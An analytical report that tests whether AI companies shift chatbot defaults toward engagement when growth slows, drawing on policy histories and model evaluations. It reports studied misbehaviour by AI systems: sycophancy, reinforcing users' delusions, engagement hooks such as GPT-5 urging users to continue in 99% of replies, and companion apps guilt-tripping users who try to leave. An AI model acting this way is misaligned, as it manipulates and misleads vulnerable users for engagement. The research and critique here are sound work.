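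Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company revises the policy every year and has adjusted its political rules in each version, including the one from September 2025. The timing of that revision is weak evidence of a link to slowing growth, because an annual revision would have come that autumn anyway. The 2026 update also added controls on Claude's use in taking physical actions and the ban on abusing the models. These policy changes don't show whether Claude's replies about politics changed.

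Anthropic had also become stricter during the slow quarter. *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company expanded its systems for catching usage policy violations in August and September, and warned investors that this could reduce revenue growth. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found breaking the policy. That is $1.7 to $2.3 billion.

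Stricter enforcement may therefore have contributed to the slowdown, much as OpenAI's finance chief believed content restrictions had reduced time spent on ChatGPT. But enforcement can't be the main cause, because even if it had removed 7% of what Anthropic would otherwise have earned that quarter, growth without it would have been 58%, still far below 144%.

The largest decisions came after Anthropic went public on 19 November. Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying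 that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic was prepared to extend it.

These decisions are only indirect evidence about defaults. They affect when customers get a new model. A company could hold a model back for security reasons while still training it to flatter people. Customers also kept using the existing Claude models during the delay. Work on alignment might change how the next model behaves, but outsiders can't check that until they can use the model. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to accept a commercial cost soon after a weak quarter. Mowshowitz had taken Anthropic's October filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so investors had some reason to be surprised.

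Anthropic's restraint may come from who controls it and not from having business customers. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In Stein's model, managers who don't fear a takeover or need to raise money have less reason to inflate current results.

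### Meta's leaked guidelines

Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of the company's internal rules for its chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe sexual acts to a child. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages allowing such conversations, Meta removed them and said they had been mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

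Slower growth can't explain the rules. Meta's revenue grew 16% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, and was still growing 22% a year in the quarter before the leak. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' restrictions and make them more engaging. According to the Journal, he told them he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the report is right, he was afraid of losing a new market to competitors while his existing business was doing very well.

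Meta also encouraged engagement with its chatbots in other ways. Its engineers began training AI characters for engagement in January 2024. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was also training chatbots to send users unprompted follow-up messages within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see, so longer conversations give it more information for targeting ads.

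But not everything in the leaked rules served engagement. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Such a paragraph seems unlikely to bring users back, and most advertisers would avoid it. Staff may simply have judged some cases badly while trying to settle thousands of awkward ones.

Meta tightened its defaults soon after the leak. A US senator opened an investigation, and Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Its revenue growth had risen to 26% by the third quarter of 2025. A defender of the slowdown hypothesis could say that faster growth made it easier for Meta to be careful, but the scandal is a simpler explanation.

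Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026. Meta could earn money from purchases completed through such an agent, which would give the company more reason to steer users toward particular sellers than to keep them talking.

### xAI and Google

xAI has made the most openly engaging product of any large AI company. In July 2025 it added companion characters to Grok, including Ani, whom Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, describes as a highly sexualized anime persona. Instructions that users extracted from the app told Ani to act as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. OpenAI's rules would forbid most of this.

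xAI was small and growing quickly. Bloomberg reported that its revenue nearly doubled to $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, excluding the social network X, which it had absorbed that March. X sold advertising, but xAI offered Ani to people who paid for Grok. Anyone who subscribes for the sake of a companion is likely to cancel when the attachment fades, so a subscription can reward dependence as strongly as advertising does.

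xAI's choices may also have affected its rivals. Nolan presents OpenAI's plan for erotica as following companies that already offered sexual companions. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst, told her that OpenAI might be trying to keep its existing users while attracting others from specialized services such as Replika. This supports the competition explanation, because one company's loosening gives the next a reason to follow.

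xAI tightened some of its rules when governments intervened. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of real women and children, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it and several regulators opened investigations. xAI then stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

Of the AI companies, Google fits a simple revenue-model explanation least well. Its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising, and that revenue grew by 14% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. Yet Gemini was unusually cautious. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024, and a year later Gemini still declined basic political questions that rival chatbots answered. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Google had no plans to put ads in Gemini and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved to ads so early.

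Google could wait to put ads in Gemini because its search engine already showed ads to people looking to buy something. It also had more to lose from a scandal than xAI did. Google was cautious about politics, but it still made Gemini harder to leave by letting it draw on past conversations by default, starting in August 2025.

### Companion apps

Companion apps sell a relationship, so they should have the strongest financial incentive to increase engagement. Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers in early 2023, Reuters reported, and charged about $70 a year for features that included erotic conversation. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, users around the world found that their companions refused sexual conversations. The company described the change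 as a safety measure.

Many users were distressed, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. In March the company restored the old behavior, but only for people who had joined before February. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The reversal shows how a company can loosen its defaults because of its existing users. In the harvesting argument, existing customers get a worse deal because they are unlikely to leave. Replika instead gave existing customers the product they preferred and newcomers the more restricted one. Existing customers' attachment made it hard for them to leave, but it also made them angry enough to cancel subscriptions and complain in public. Replika didn't publish revenue figures that would show whether its growth had slowed.

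By contrast, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It didn't reverse the decision. The company earned money from subscriptions and ads and expected its revenue to reach $50 million a year by the end of 2025. It had about 20 million monthly users, roughly as many as a year earlier. The slowdown hypothesis would predict that a company with so little user growth would try to keep its users.

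Character.AI faced lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, introduced the day before the company's announcement. Its chief executive expected to lose users, though the company said that minors made up less than 10% of its users. That figure relied on the ages people gave when they signed up.

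### Which companies loosen?

| Company and date | Main revenue | Growth at the time | Choice | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Business use, by the token | 132% in the quarter | Promised no ads in Claude | Away from engagement |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | The same | 47% in the quarter, down from 144% | Relaxed two usage rules, added others | Mixed; defaults unknown |
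| Meta, before August 2025 | Advertising | 22% a year, up from 16% | Allowed romantic talk with children | Loosening and engagement tilt |
| Meta, from August 2025 | Advertising | 26% a year, rising | Restricted teenagers' chats | Tightening |
| xAI, July 2025 | Ads on X; subscriptions for Grok | Fast, from a small base | Launched Ani | Loosening and engagement tilt |
| Google, 2024 to 2025 | Advertising | 14 to 15% a year, steady | Declined political questions | Tightening |
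| Replika, February 2023 | Subscriptions | Not public | Removed erotic chat | Tightening |
| Replika, March 2023 | Subscriptions | Not public | Restored it for older users | Loosening |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Subscriptions and ads | Revenue rising, users flat | Ended open-ended chat for minors | Tightening |

In the table, none of the clear cases of loosened defaults followed a known fall in revenue growth. Meta's revenue growth was speeding up and xAI's was rapid. Anthropic relaxed its usage rules after a slowdown, but the change was part of an annual revision and concerned what customers may do.

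Both the clearest loosening and the sharpest tightening occurred in consumer products. The clearest loosening was at Meta, xAI and Replika, and OpenAI's more permissive Model Spec of February 2025 is another example of loosening in consumer products. Chatbots that offer romance attract devoted users but also lawsuits and regulators, so their makers have strong reasons both to loosen and to tighten restrictions.

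The pattern also depends on which rules we compare. Business customers have little use for romance or erotica, so if we compare rules on those, most examples will come from consumer apps. For a company that sells to businesses or governments, the equivalent would be looser rules on hacking, surveillance, weapons or political campaigning. OpenAI, for example, removed its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024. It was then growing quickly, led the market and was not trying to please consumers, so the change doesn't fit any of the obvious groups.

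Late entrants have a reason to offer what the leader refuses. xAI is a good example, and Meta, which launched its assistant almost a year after ChatGPT, is a fairly good one. But Google and Anthropic also released their chatbots after OpenAI, and neither tried to win users with sexual companions. Being late may matter most to a company that has no other way to stand out.

Reliance on advertising doesn't explain the differences between companies well either. Google kept Gemini cautious while earning most of its revenue from ads, and Replika and xAI sold romantic companions by subscription. The revenue-model explanation works better when it is based on what customers are paying for. Customers who pay for companionship reward a chatbot they feel attached to, which customers who pay for finished work have less reason to do.

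Even this version may confuse cause and effect, because companies choose their revenue models. Anthropic's founders worried about AI risk before they had any customers, and that worry could have led them both to avoid advertising and to write cautious rules. Companies that change how they earn money offer a better test. OpenAI shelved its adult-content plan as it turned toward business customers, who Axios argued in March 2026 want text and software agents, not erotic conversations. But OpenAI had also just started selling ads and had other reasons to drop the plan, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of business revenue.

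### What business customers reward

An AI company that sells to businesses may still be tempted to please consumers, because some of those businesses build consumer products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has separate guidelines for consumer-facing chatbots and products for minors. A companion app that pays Anthropic by the token still needs its own users to come back. Replika was once this kind of customer for OpenAI.

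Large customers can also press AI companies for fewer restrictions. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides were still in court when Anthropic filed to go public. The dispute concerned contract terms and permitted uses, not Claude's defaults, but it shows that a business or government customer may want fewer restrictions than consumers would ask for.

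Anthropic's revenue is concentrated enough to give its largest customers real influence. Nolan reports that the top five supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. No individual ChatGPT subscriber has comparable influence. But a supplier can often satisfy a large customer with a special arrangement that leaves the defaults unchanged for everyone else.

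Flattery helps an AI company less when customers can check the work. Programmers can test code, and in 2025 they complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, kept telling them "You're absolutely right!" Their annoyance gave Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce the habit, though having business customers hadn't prevented it. A strategy memo or a performance review is harder to check. A manager who tries two models for an afternoon may prefer the one that praises the plan. If employees' satisfaction ratings decide which contract a company renews, the supplier has much the same incentive to flatter as the maker of a consumer chatbot.

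## Have the models themselves become more engaging or more permissive?

Researchers can measure changes in default behavior by giving a company's older and newer models the same messages and comparing the replies. Most such tests since 2025 have found that OpenAI's newer models flatter people less than GPT-4o did and are less likely to encourage delusions. The main exception is a test in which GPT-5 was far more likely than GPT-4o to encourage people to continue risky conversations.

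### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same conversations

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5 includes several models, and OpenAI lists Instant, the fast one, as GPT-4o's successor, so these are the right two to compare.

Kirgis and colleagues used 14 opening messages. In one, a person who has slept for two hours believes that elevators are stopping on the floors they think of. In another, someone suspects that a research station is controlling the weather. A third model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking, and kept each conversation going for 20 turns. The researchers ran every scenario with both models, once on the ChatGPT website and once through the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. This produced 56 conversations.

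Two research assistants marked every reply for four harmful behaviors (flattery, raising the emotional stakes, treating a delusion as true and giving harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They scored the strength of each instance from one to three, and a reply could contain several instances.

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o by API | GPT-5 by API |
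|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| All helpful behaviors | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

With GPT-5, ChatGPT's harmful score fell by 69%, far more than chance would produce. The rise in helpful behavior was within the margin of error. GPT-5 still flattered the user more than it pushed back. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be riding in an ambulance and then to have reached the hospital, and GPT-5 continued in an encouraging tone.

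GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in ChatGPT, but at different times. GPT-4o suggested it most around the fourth reply and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on, which is when a person developing a delusion would need it.

Fourteen scenarios are a small sample, and the improvement varied by topic. In open-ended intellectual discussions, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o. The two assistants agreed only moderately about individual replies, and hardly at all about what counted as harmful advice. But the main results were the same with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5's.

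### The same access point, two months apart

OpenAI says the API version of GPT-5 in this study points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. The scores suggest that the API and ChatGPT match only loosely. The match was poor for GPT-4o, which suggested outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Someone who tested only the API would have concluded that GPT-5 cut the harmful score by 85% and raised the helpful score seventeenfold. The two can differ in system prompts, safety filters and further training, and outsiders can't see which of these differed.

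The API results also changed over time. In mid-August 2025, just after GPT-5's release, the SpiralBench benchmark put the same 14 openings to GPT-5 and GPT-4o through the API. With GPT-5 as the grader, GPT-5's harmful score was about ten times its helpful score. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, GPT-5's helpful score was higher by roughly the same factor, though their human graders found a smaller gap. GPT-4o's scores barely changed between the two tests, so differences in how they were run are unlikely to explain the reversal.

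OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%. The update may well have caused the reversal, if the October tests came after it. Either way, a researcher who treated GPT-5 as one fixed model, dated to its August release, would have put the improvement up to two months too early. That error matters here because the number of daily ChatGPT users stopped growing between the release and the update.

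### Replaying real conversations

A simulated user may not behave like a person in trouble. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly around 20 messages long. They showed each model the text up to one of the person's messages and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply contained behaviors such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic affection. For the next message, the researchers returned to the original log instead of continuing from the model's reply, so every model faced the same conversation.

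OpenAI's models got worse with GPT-4o, then improved. The rate of delusional behavior rose from 32% with GPT-4 Turbo to 50% with GPT-4o, then fell to 16% with GPT-5.4. Sycophancy fell from 36% with GPT-4o to 21% with GPT-5.4, roughly the same as with GPT-4 Turbo. Relationship-building behavior, which includes romantic affection, fell from 36% to 11%. In conversations about suicide or violence, GPT-4 Turbo discouraged harm 13% of the time, and GPT-5.4 63%.

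These behaviors matter for engagement as well as safety. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The romantic messages may not have caused this, since people already attached to a chatbot are more likely both to flirt and to keep talking. Still, a company that wanted longer conversations regardless of the harm would have a reason to leave such behavior in, and OpenAI's newer models show less of it.

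The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because the researchers picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. The automated judge also agreed with human labels only about 78% of the time. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a fall from 50% to 16%.

### A test on which GPT-5 did worse

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 53% of its replies and GPT-4o in 43%, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. With only 120 prompts, that gap could be due to chance. Futurism reports that GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note and listed methods of self-harm, while GPT-4o had refused both requests. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect improvements it made in early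 October.

The other result is much too large to be chance. GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its replies, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. The gap must come from a difference in how the models usually ended their replies, not just from GPT-4o refusing more often and so having nothing further to offer. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 43% of the prompts, and most of those answers did not encourage the user to continue.

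This behavior is an engagement tilt by this report's definition, and the strongest measured example at OpenAI. It doesn't fit the slowdown hypothesis well, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, about a month before outside data showed that daily users had stopped growing. The behavior could have come from a late change to the system prompt, but if it came from training, it was there before the slowdown was visible.

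This result is consistent with the findings on delusions. A model can flatter people less and still end every reply with an offer of more help, and it can challenge a delusion while answering a request that its predecessor would have refused. Whether GPT-5 was "safer" than GPT-4o in the autumn of 2025 depended on which of these behaviors a researcher measured.

### Other companies' models

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models from six companies on 969 opening messages, all taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the replies against nine rules. The rules forbid flattery, claims to have feelings, and "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for.

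xAI's models changed most. Grok 3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the highest rate of any model, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, in 13.8%, the lowest. OpenAI's models also improved from one generation to the next, while Google's went up and down. Three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026 hardly differed, going from 30.8% to 28.6%.

The Grok result is surprising because the same company launched Ani, a companion character. But a model's ordinary replies may reveal little about the products built on it. A companion character has its own instructions, which this test doesn't cover.

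Two features of the test could exaggerate progress. Huang and colleagues kept only the checks that at least one of three older models had failed, which puts those three at a disadvantage. They also published the messages in May 2026, so companies could have trained later models on them. However, Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, also did best on a set of longer conversations that the researchers had kept private. The overall rate is a more serious limitation for this question because it combines nine rules, so it can fall even if a model uses more engagement hooks than before.

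In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that sycophancy had neither improved nor worsened across the industry. They wrote two messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger, with the user leaning in opposite directions. They sent the messages to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model gave more arguments in favor. Since 2024 the average has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero.

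The method would miss some changes. In 27% of cases the reply contained no argument on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted these replies as evenly balanced, which makes all the models look more alike. Averaging over 17 companies could also hide an increase in sycophancy in one company's models if other companies' models became less sycophantic.

### Would more flattery even help?

Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make decisions, some of them with help from a chatbot. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, people rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. These differences are tiny, but they are the opposite of what a company would want if it used flattery to attract users.

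This seems to conflict with *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, since published in *Science*, which found that participants preferred sycophantic replies. But its experiments compared a chatbot that took the participant's side in a personal conflict with one that didn't, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one. The *Science* paper also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and took the user's side in 51% of the disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

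Both results could be right if people like agreement only up to a point and today's chatbots have already reached it. A company whose growth had slowed would then gain little by adding more flattery. It would do better to add features such as memory, reminders or an offer at the end of each reply, which tests of sycophancy would not detect. But the evidence for such a limit comes mostly from decisions about money and policy, and people may want more validation when discussing a breakup.

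### Attempts to stop people leaving

The most direct way to test whether a model is tilted toward engagement is to see how it responds when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports such a test of six companion apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A simulated user exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said it was time to go. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye.

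A researcher could repeat this test every month on any chatbot, and the result would be hard to mistake for ordinary helpfulness. But the study covers each app at only one point in time and leaves out general chatbots, so it can't show whether these tactics become more common when growth slows.

Users' complaints are a poor measure of how a model's behavior has changed. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was neutral and the other contained a manipulative pattern. Participants readily noticed sexual roleplay or a false show of authority, but they often missed flattery and wordiness or took them for normal chatbot behavior. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 provoked an outcry because its flattery was so crude. A company that made its models more flattering gradually might get very few complaints.

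### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI's tests of compliance with its Model Spec cover more of its models than the outside comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Guo and Wolfe report that compliance among the fast models rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. Among the slower reasoning models, it rose from 80% for o3 to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came with GPT-5. Compliance later rose two points among the fast models and fell two points among the reasoning models, but with 596 prompts, changes that small could be chance.

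OpenAI acknowledges that judging older models by newer rules favors the newer models, but believes the effect is small. The test also covers much more than engagement. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was widest, at almost 30 points, in the part of the Spec about doing good work, which has little to do with keeping people talking. A model could become more engaging and still score higher overall by following instructions better.

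### Set against the growth record

GPT-4o, which encouraged delusions more than any other OpenAI model in the replayed conversations, became ChatGPT's default in May 2024, when growth was very fast. In October 2025, the month Turley declared the "Code Orange", an OpenAI update made the default model more careful with people in distress. GPT-5.4, which did much better than GPT-4o, was available by March 2026, when user growth was slow and OpenAI was missing sales targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus models broke about as many EUDAIMONIA rules in September 2026, during the company's slow quarter, as they had in February. None of these studies includes GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released during its revenue plateau.

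The order is nearly the opposite of what the slowdown hypothesis predicts, but the models match the dates only loosely because companies change their defaults without changing the model's name. The GPT-4o that Kirgis and colleagues tested in October 2025 differed from the version OpenAI launched in May 2024, and few outsiders saved enough replies from the earlier versions to compare them.

Most tests also leave out the consumer product's personalization. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which don't draw on memory, and Moore and colleagues tested models without any memory system. Personalization was one of the priorities in Altman's "code red" memo. If OpenAI responded to slower growth by having ChatGPT remember more about each user, these tests would show no change.

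Testing models on short conversations may also make them look safer than they are. When Moore and colleagues put another 350 messages from the original log before a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. The heaviest users, who matter most to a company counting daily visits, are the most likely to have such long histories. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support, many of whom had drifted from practical tasks into personal reliance without noticing.

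A cold or unhelpful model can also do well on a test that counts only failings of excessive warmth, such as sycophancy. In the replayed conversations, Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had the lowest sycophancy rate (10%) and one of the lowest rates of delusional behavior. But it discouraged harm only 5% of the time, less than any other model the study singles out. GPT-5's low flattery scores could similarly reflect the coldness users complained about in August 2025, as well as better judgment. If OpenAI later made its models warmer to win those users back, the models' scores might worsen even if nobody was worse off.

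None of these series is long enough to show how one company's defaults respond to its growth. Conlon and Schwardmann's is the longest, at almost three years, but it pools many companies, and the model that rated the replies had to be replaced when Anthropic retired it. Guo and Wolfe give three scores for ChatGPT's fast default models over about two years. These can show that GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o, but they can't separate the effect of a slowdown from the steady improvement of the technology or from the lawsuits from the same months.

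## What evidence would confirm or refute the hypothesis?

A skeptic can dismiss much of the evidence so far because the people who cite it chose the cases, the dates and the definition of "slowing" after they knew what had happened. To convince the skeptic, researchers would have to publish these choices before collecting the data.

### Deciding what counts as a slowdown

When Anthropic's revenue growth slowed depends on how a slowdown is defined. From the second quarter of 2025, its revenue grew by 109%, 76%, 48%, 132%, 144% and 47% a quarter. If a slowdown is two consecutive falls in the growth rate, only the last quarter of 2025 qualifies, and the document to examine is the constitution of January 2026. If it is a growth rate that more than halves in one quarter, only the third quarter of 2026 qualifies, and the document is the usage policy of October 2026. Both definitions are reasonable,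 so anyone who reads the two documents before choosing a definition can pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

One workable rule is to call growth slow if, for two quarters in a row, it is less than half its average over the four quarters before the fall. Anthropic's growth averaged 100% over the four quarters to June 2026, so its cut-off is 50%. Growth in the third quarter was below that, and the company will meet the definition if its revenue in the last quarter of 2026 is less than about $25.4 billion. But third-quarter growth fell below the cut-off only because of price cuts. Researchers should therefore name two or three other cut-offs in advance and report the results for all of them.

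Researchers also have to choose one source for the revenue figures in advance. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) appeared in mid-October, and Anthropic's filing in early November gave a growth rate two points higher. With a cut-off at 46%, the quarter would have changed category within three weeks. OpenAI's annualised revenue is even less suitable because it is partly a forecast. According to Landymore, the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Filed accounts are better, but quarterly accounts can hide a plateau like OpenAI's in late 2026, so monthly revenue would be better still.

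Total revenue may also be the wrong measure. Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026) reports that businesses now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue. Researchers should therefore also test whether slowing growth in consumer revenue predicts changes in ChatGPT's defaults.

### Judging rule changes without knowing their dates

Coders who believe the hypothesis will tend to read a rule change as a loosening if they know it dates from a bad quarter, so they should classify changes without knowing when they happened. Researchers can remove dates, version numbers and model names, then show each coder the old and new wording side by side in random order, so that the coder doesn't know which is newer. The coder says which wording permits more, and separately which is more likely to keep people using the product.

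Some coders will recognize the text anyway, because OpenAI's rules for teenagers were in the news. The researchers can ask coders to guess each text's date, and check whether the results change without the coders who guess well.

Coders should judge each change separately because a single revision can contain changes in opposite directions. OpenAI's September 2025 revision of the Model Spec tightened the rules for models acting on a user's behalf by requiring them to stay within an agreed scope. It also replaced flat refusals with "safe completion", a style meant to give more help in borderline cases, which is closer to a loosening.

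Grading chatbot replies consistently takes practice. When two research assistants graded the same ChatGPT replies for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers think more training and fewer, clearly separate categories would have raised the correlation.

### Testing every default model

Researchers also need to send the same set of prompts to each company's default model every month. They have to collect the responses at the time because companies remove older models. In February and March 2026 alone, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, and any versions still available to developers are a poor substitute for the ones in ChatGPT.

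The prompts should cover ordinary requests as well as crises, and in some the user should say goodbye. Researchers should send them from new accounts and from accounts with months of remembered conversations. They should keep some prompts private so that companies can't train on them. They should also store every reply so that they can apply any better grading method to old and new replies alike.

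The test must be large enough to detect a modest change. On Kirgis and colleagues' scale for raising the emotional stakes, GPT-5 in ChatGPT averaged 0.28 across 14 conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the average is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction. Researchers would need roughly 300 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1. At 20 turns each, that is 6,000 replies per model, and Kirgis and colleagues' assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand. A monthly test would probably have to use mostly short conversations, with some long ones.

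### Comparing companies over the same months

Economists would use *difference-in-differences* to separate the effect of a slowdown from changes that would have happened anyway. They measure how much the affected group changed, then subtract how much an unaffected group changed over the same period.

In this invented example, the measure is the share of replies that end by encouraging the user to continue.

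| | Before the slowdown | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that slowed | 20% | 32% | +12 points |
| Company that kept growing | 18% | 26% | +8 points |
| Difference | | | +4 points |

The first company's models changed by 12 points when its revenue growth slowed. The second company's models changed by 8 points without a slowdown, perhaps because the whole industry had adopted a new style. The estimated effect of the slowdown is the difference, 4 points.

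The method assumes that the two companies would have changed equally if neither had slowed. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two companies changed equally in earlier months. If the first company's rate was already rising 4 points faster than the second's, the slowdown doesn't explain the difference. They can also repeat the calculation for dates when neither company slowed. If differences of 4 points are common at those dates, the same difference after a slowdown is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

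Chatbot companies are hard to use as comparisons for one another because they watch each other. If the growing company copies the slowing company's new style, the method subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure. And if the slowing company slowed because the growing company took its customers, the growing company was affected too. Using several comparison companies helps, particularly if some sell to different customers.

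In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to nearly 50%. This allows an unusually good comparison, because the two companies grew at almost the same rate after moving in opposite directions. If the change in growth matters, Claude should have shifted toward engagement relative to ChatGPT in the following months. If only the level of growth matters, there should be no difference. However, Claude's customers are mostly businesses, so the two products might have diverged anyway.

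### How little ten revisions can prove

Suppose a company revises its rules ten times, five times while growth is slow and five times while it is fast. Four of the revisions made during slow growth loosen the rules, compared with one of those made during fast growth. This looks like strong support for the hypothesis.

If growth made no difference, any five of the ten revisions would be equally likely to be the loosenings. There are 252 ways to choose five things from ten. To get four slow and one fast, there are 5 ways to choose the four slow revisions and 5 ways to choose the fast one, which makes 25. There is one more way in which all five are slow. So the probability of a split at least this lopsided is

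(25 + 1) / 252 = 26/252 ≈ 10%

This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which counts only splits in the direction that the hypothesis predicts. The result means that coincidence alone would produce such a pattern about one time in ten, not that the hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true. Researchers usually want a probability below one in twenty. With ten revisions, only a split of five to nothing would meet that standard, at 1/252, or 0.4%. With twenty, a split of eight loosenings to two would also meet it, at about 1.2%.

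OpenAI's actual record provides less evidence. Only one of its six dated revisions of the Model Spec loosened the rules overall, and it was one of the two made before ChatGPT's usage flattened. If the timing were random, a single loosening would be among those two one time in three. All four tightenings came after usage flattened, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1/15, or about 7%. The record is evidence against the hypothesis, but doesn't refute it by this standard.

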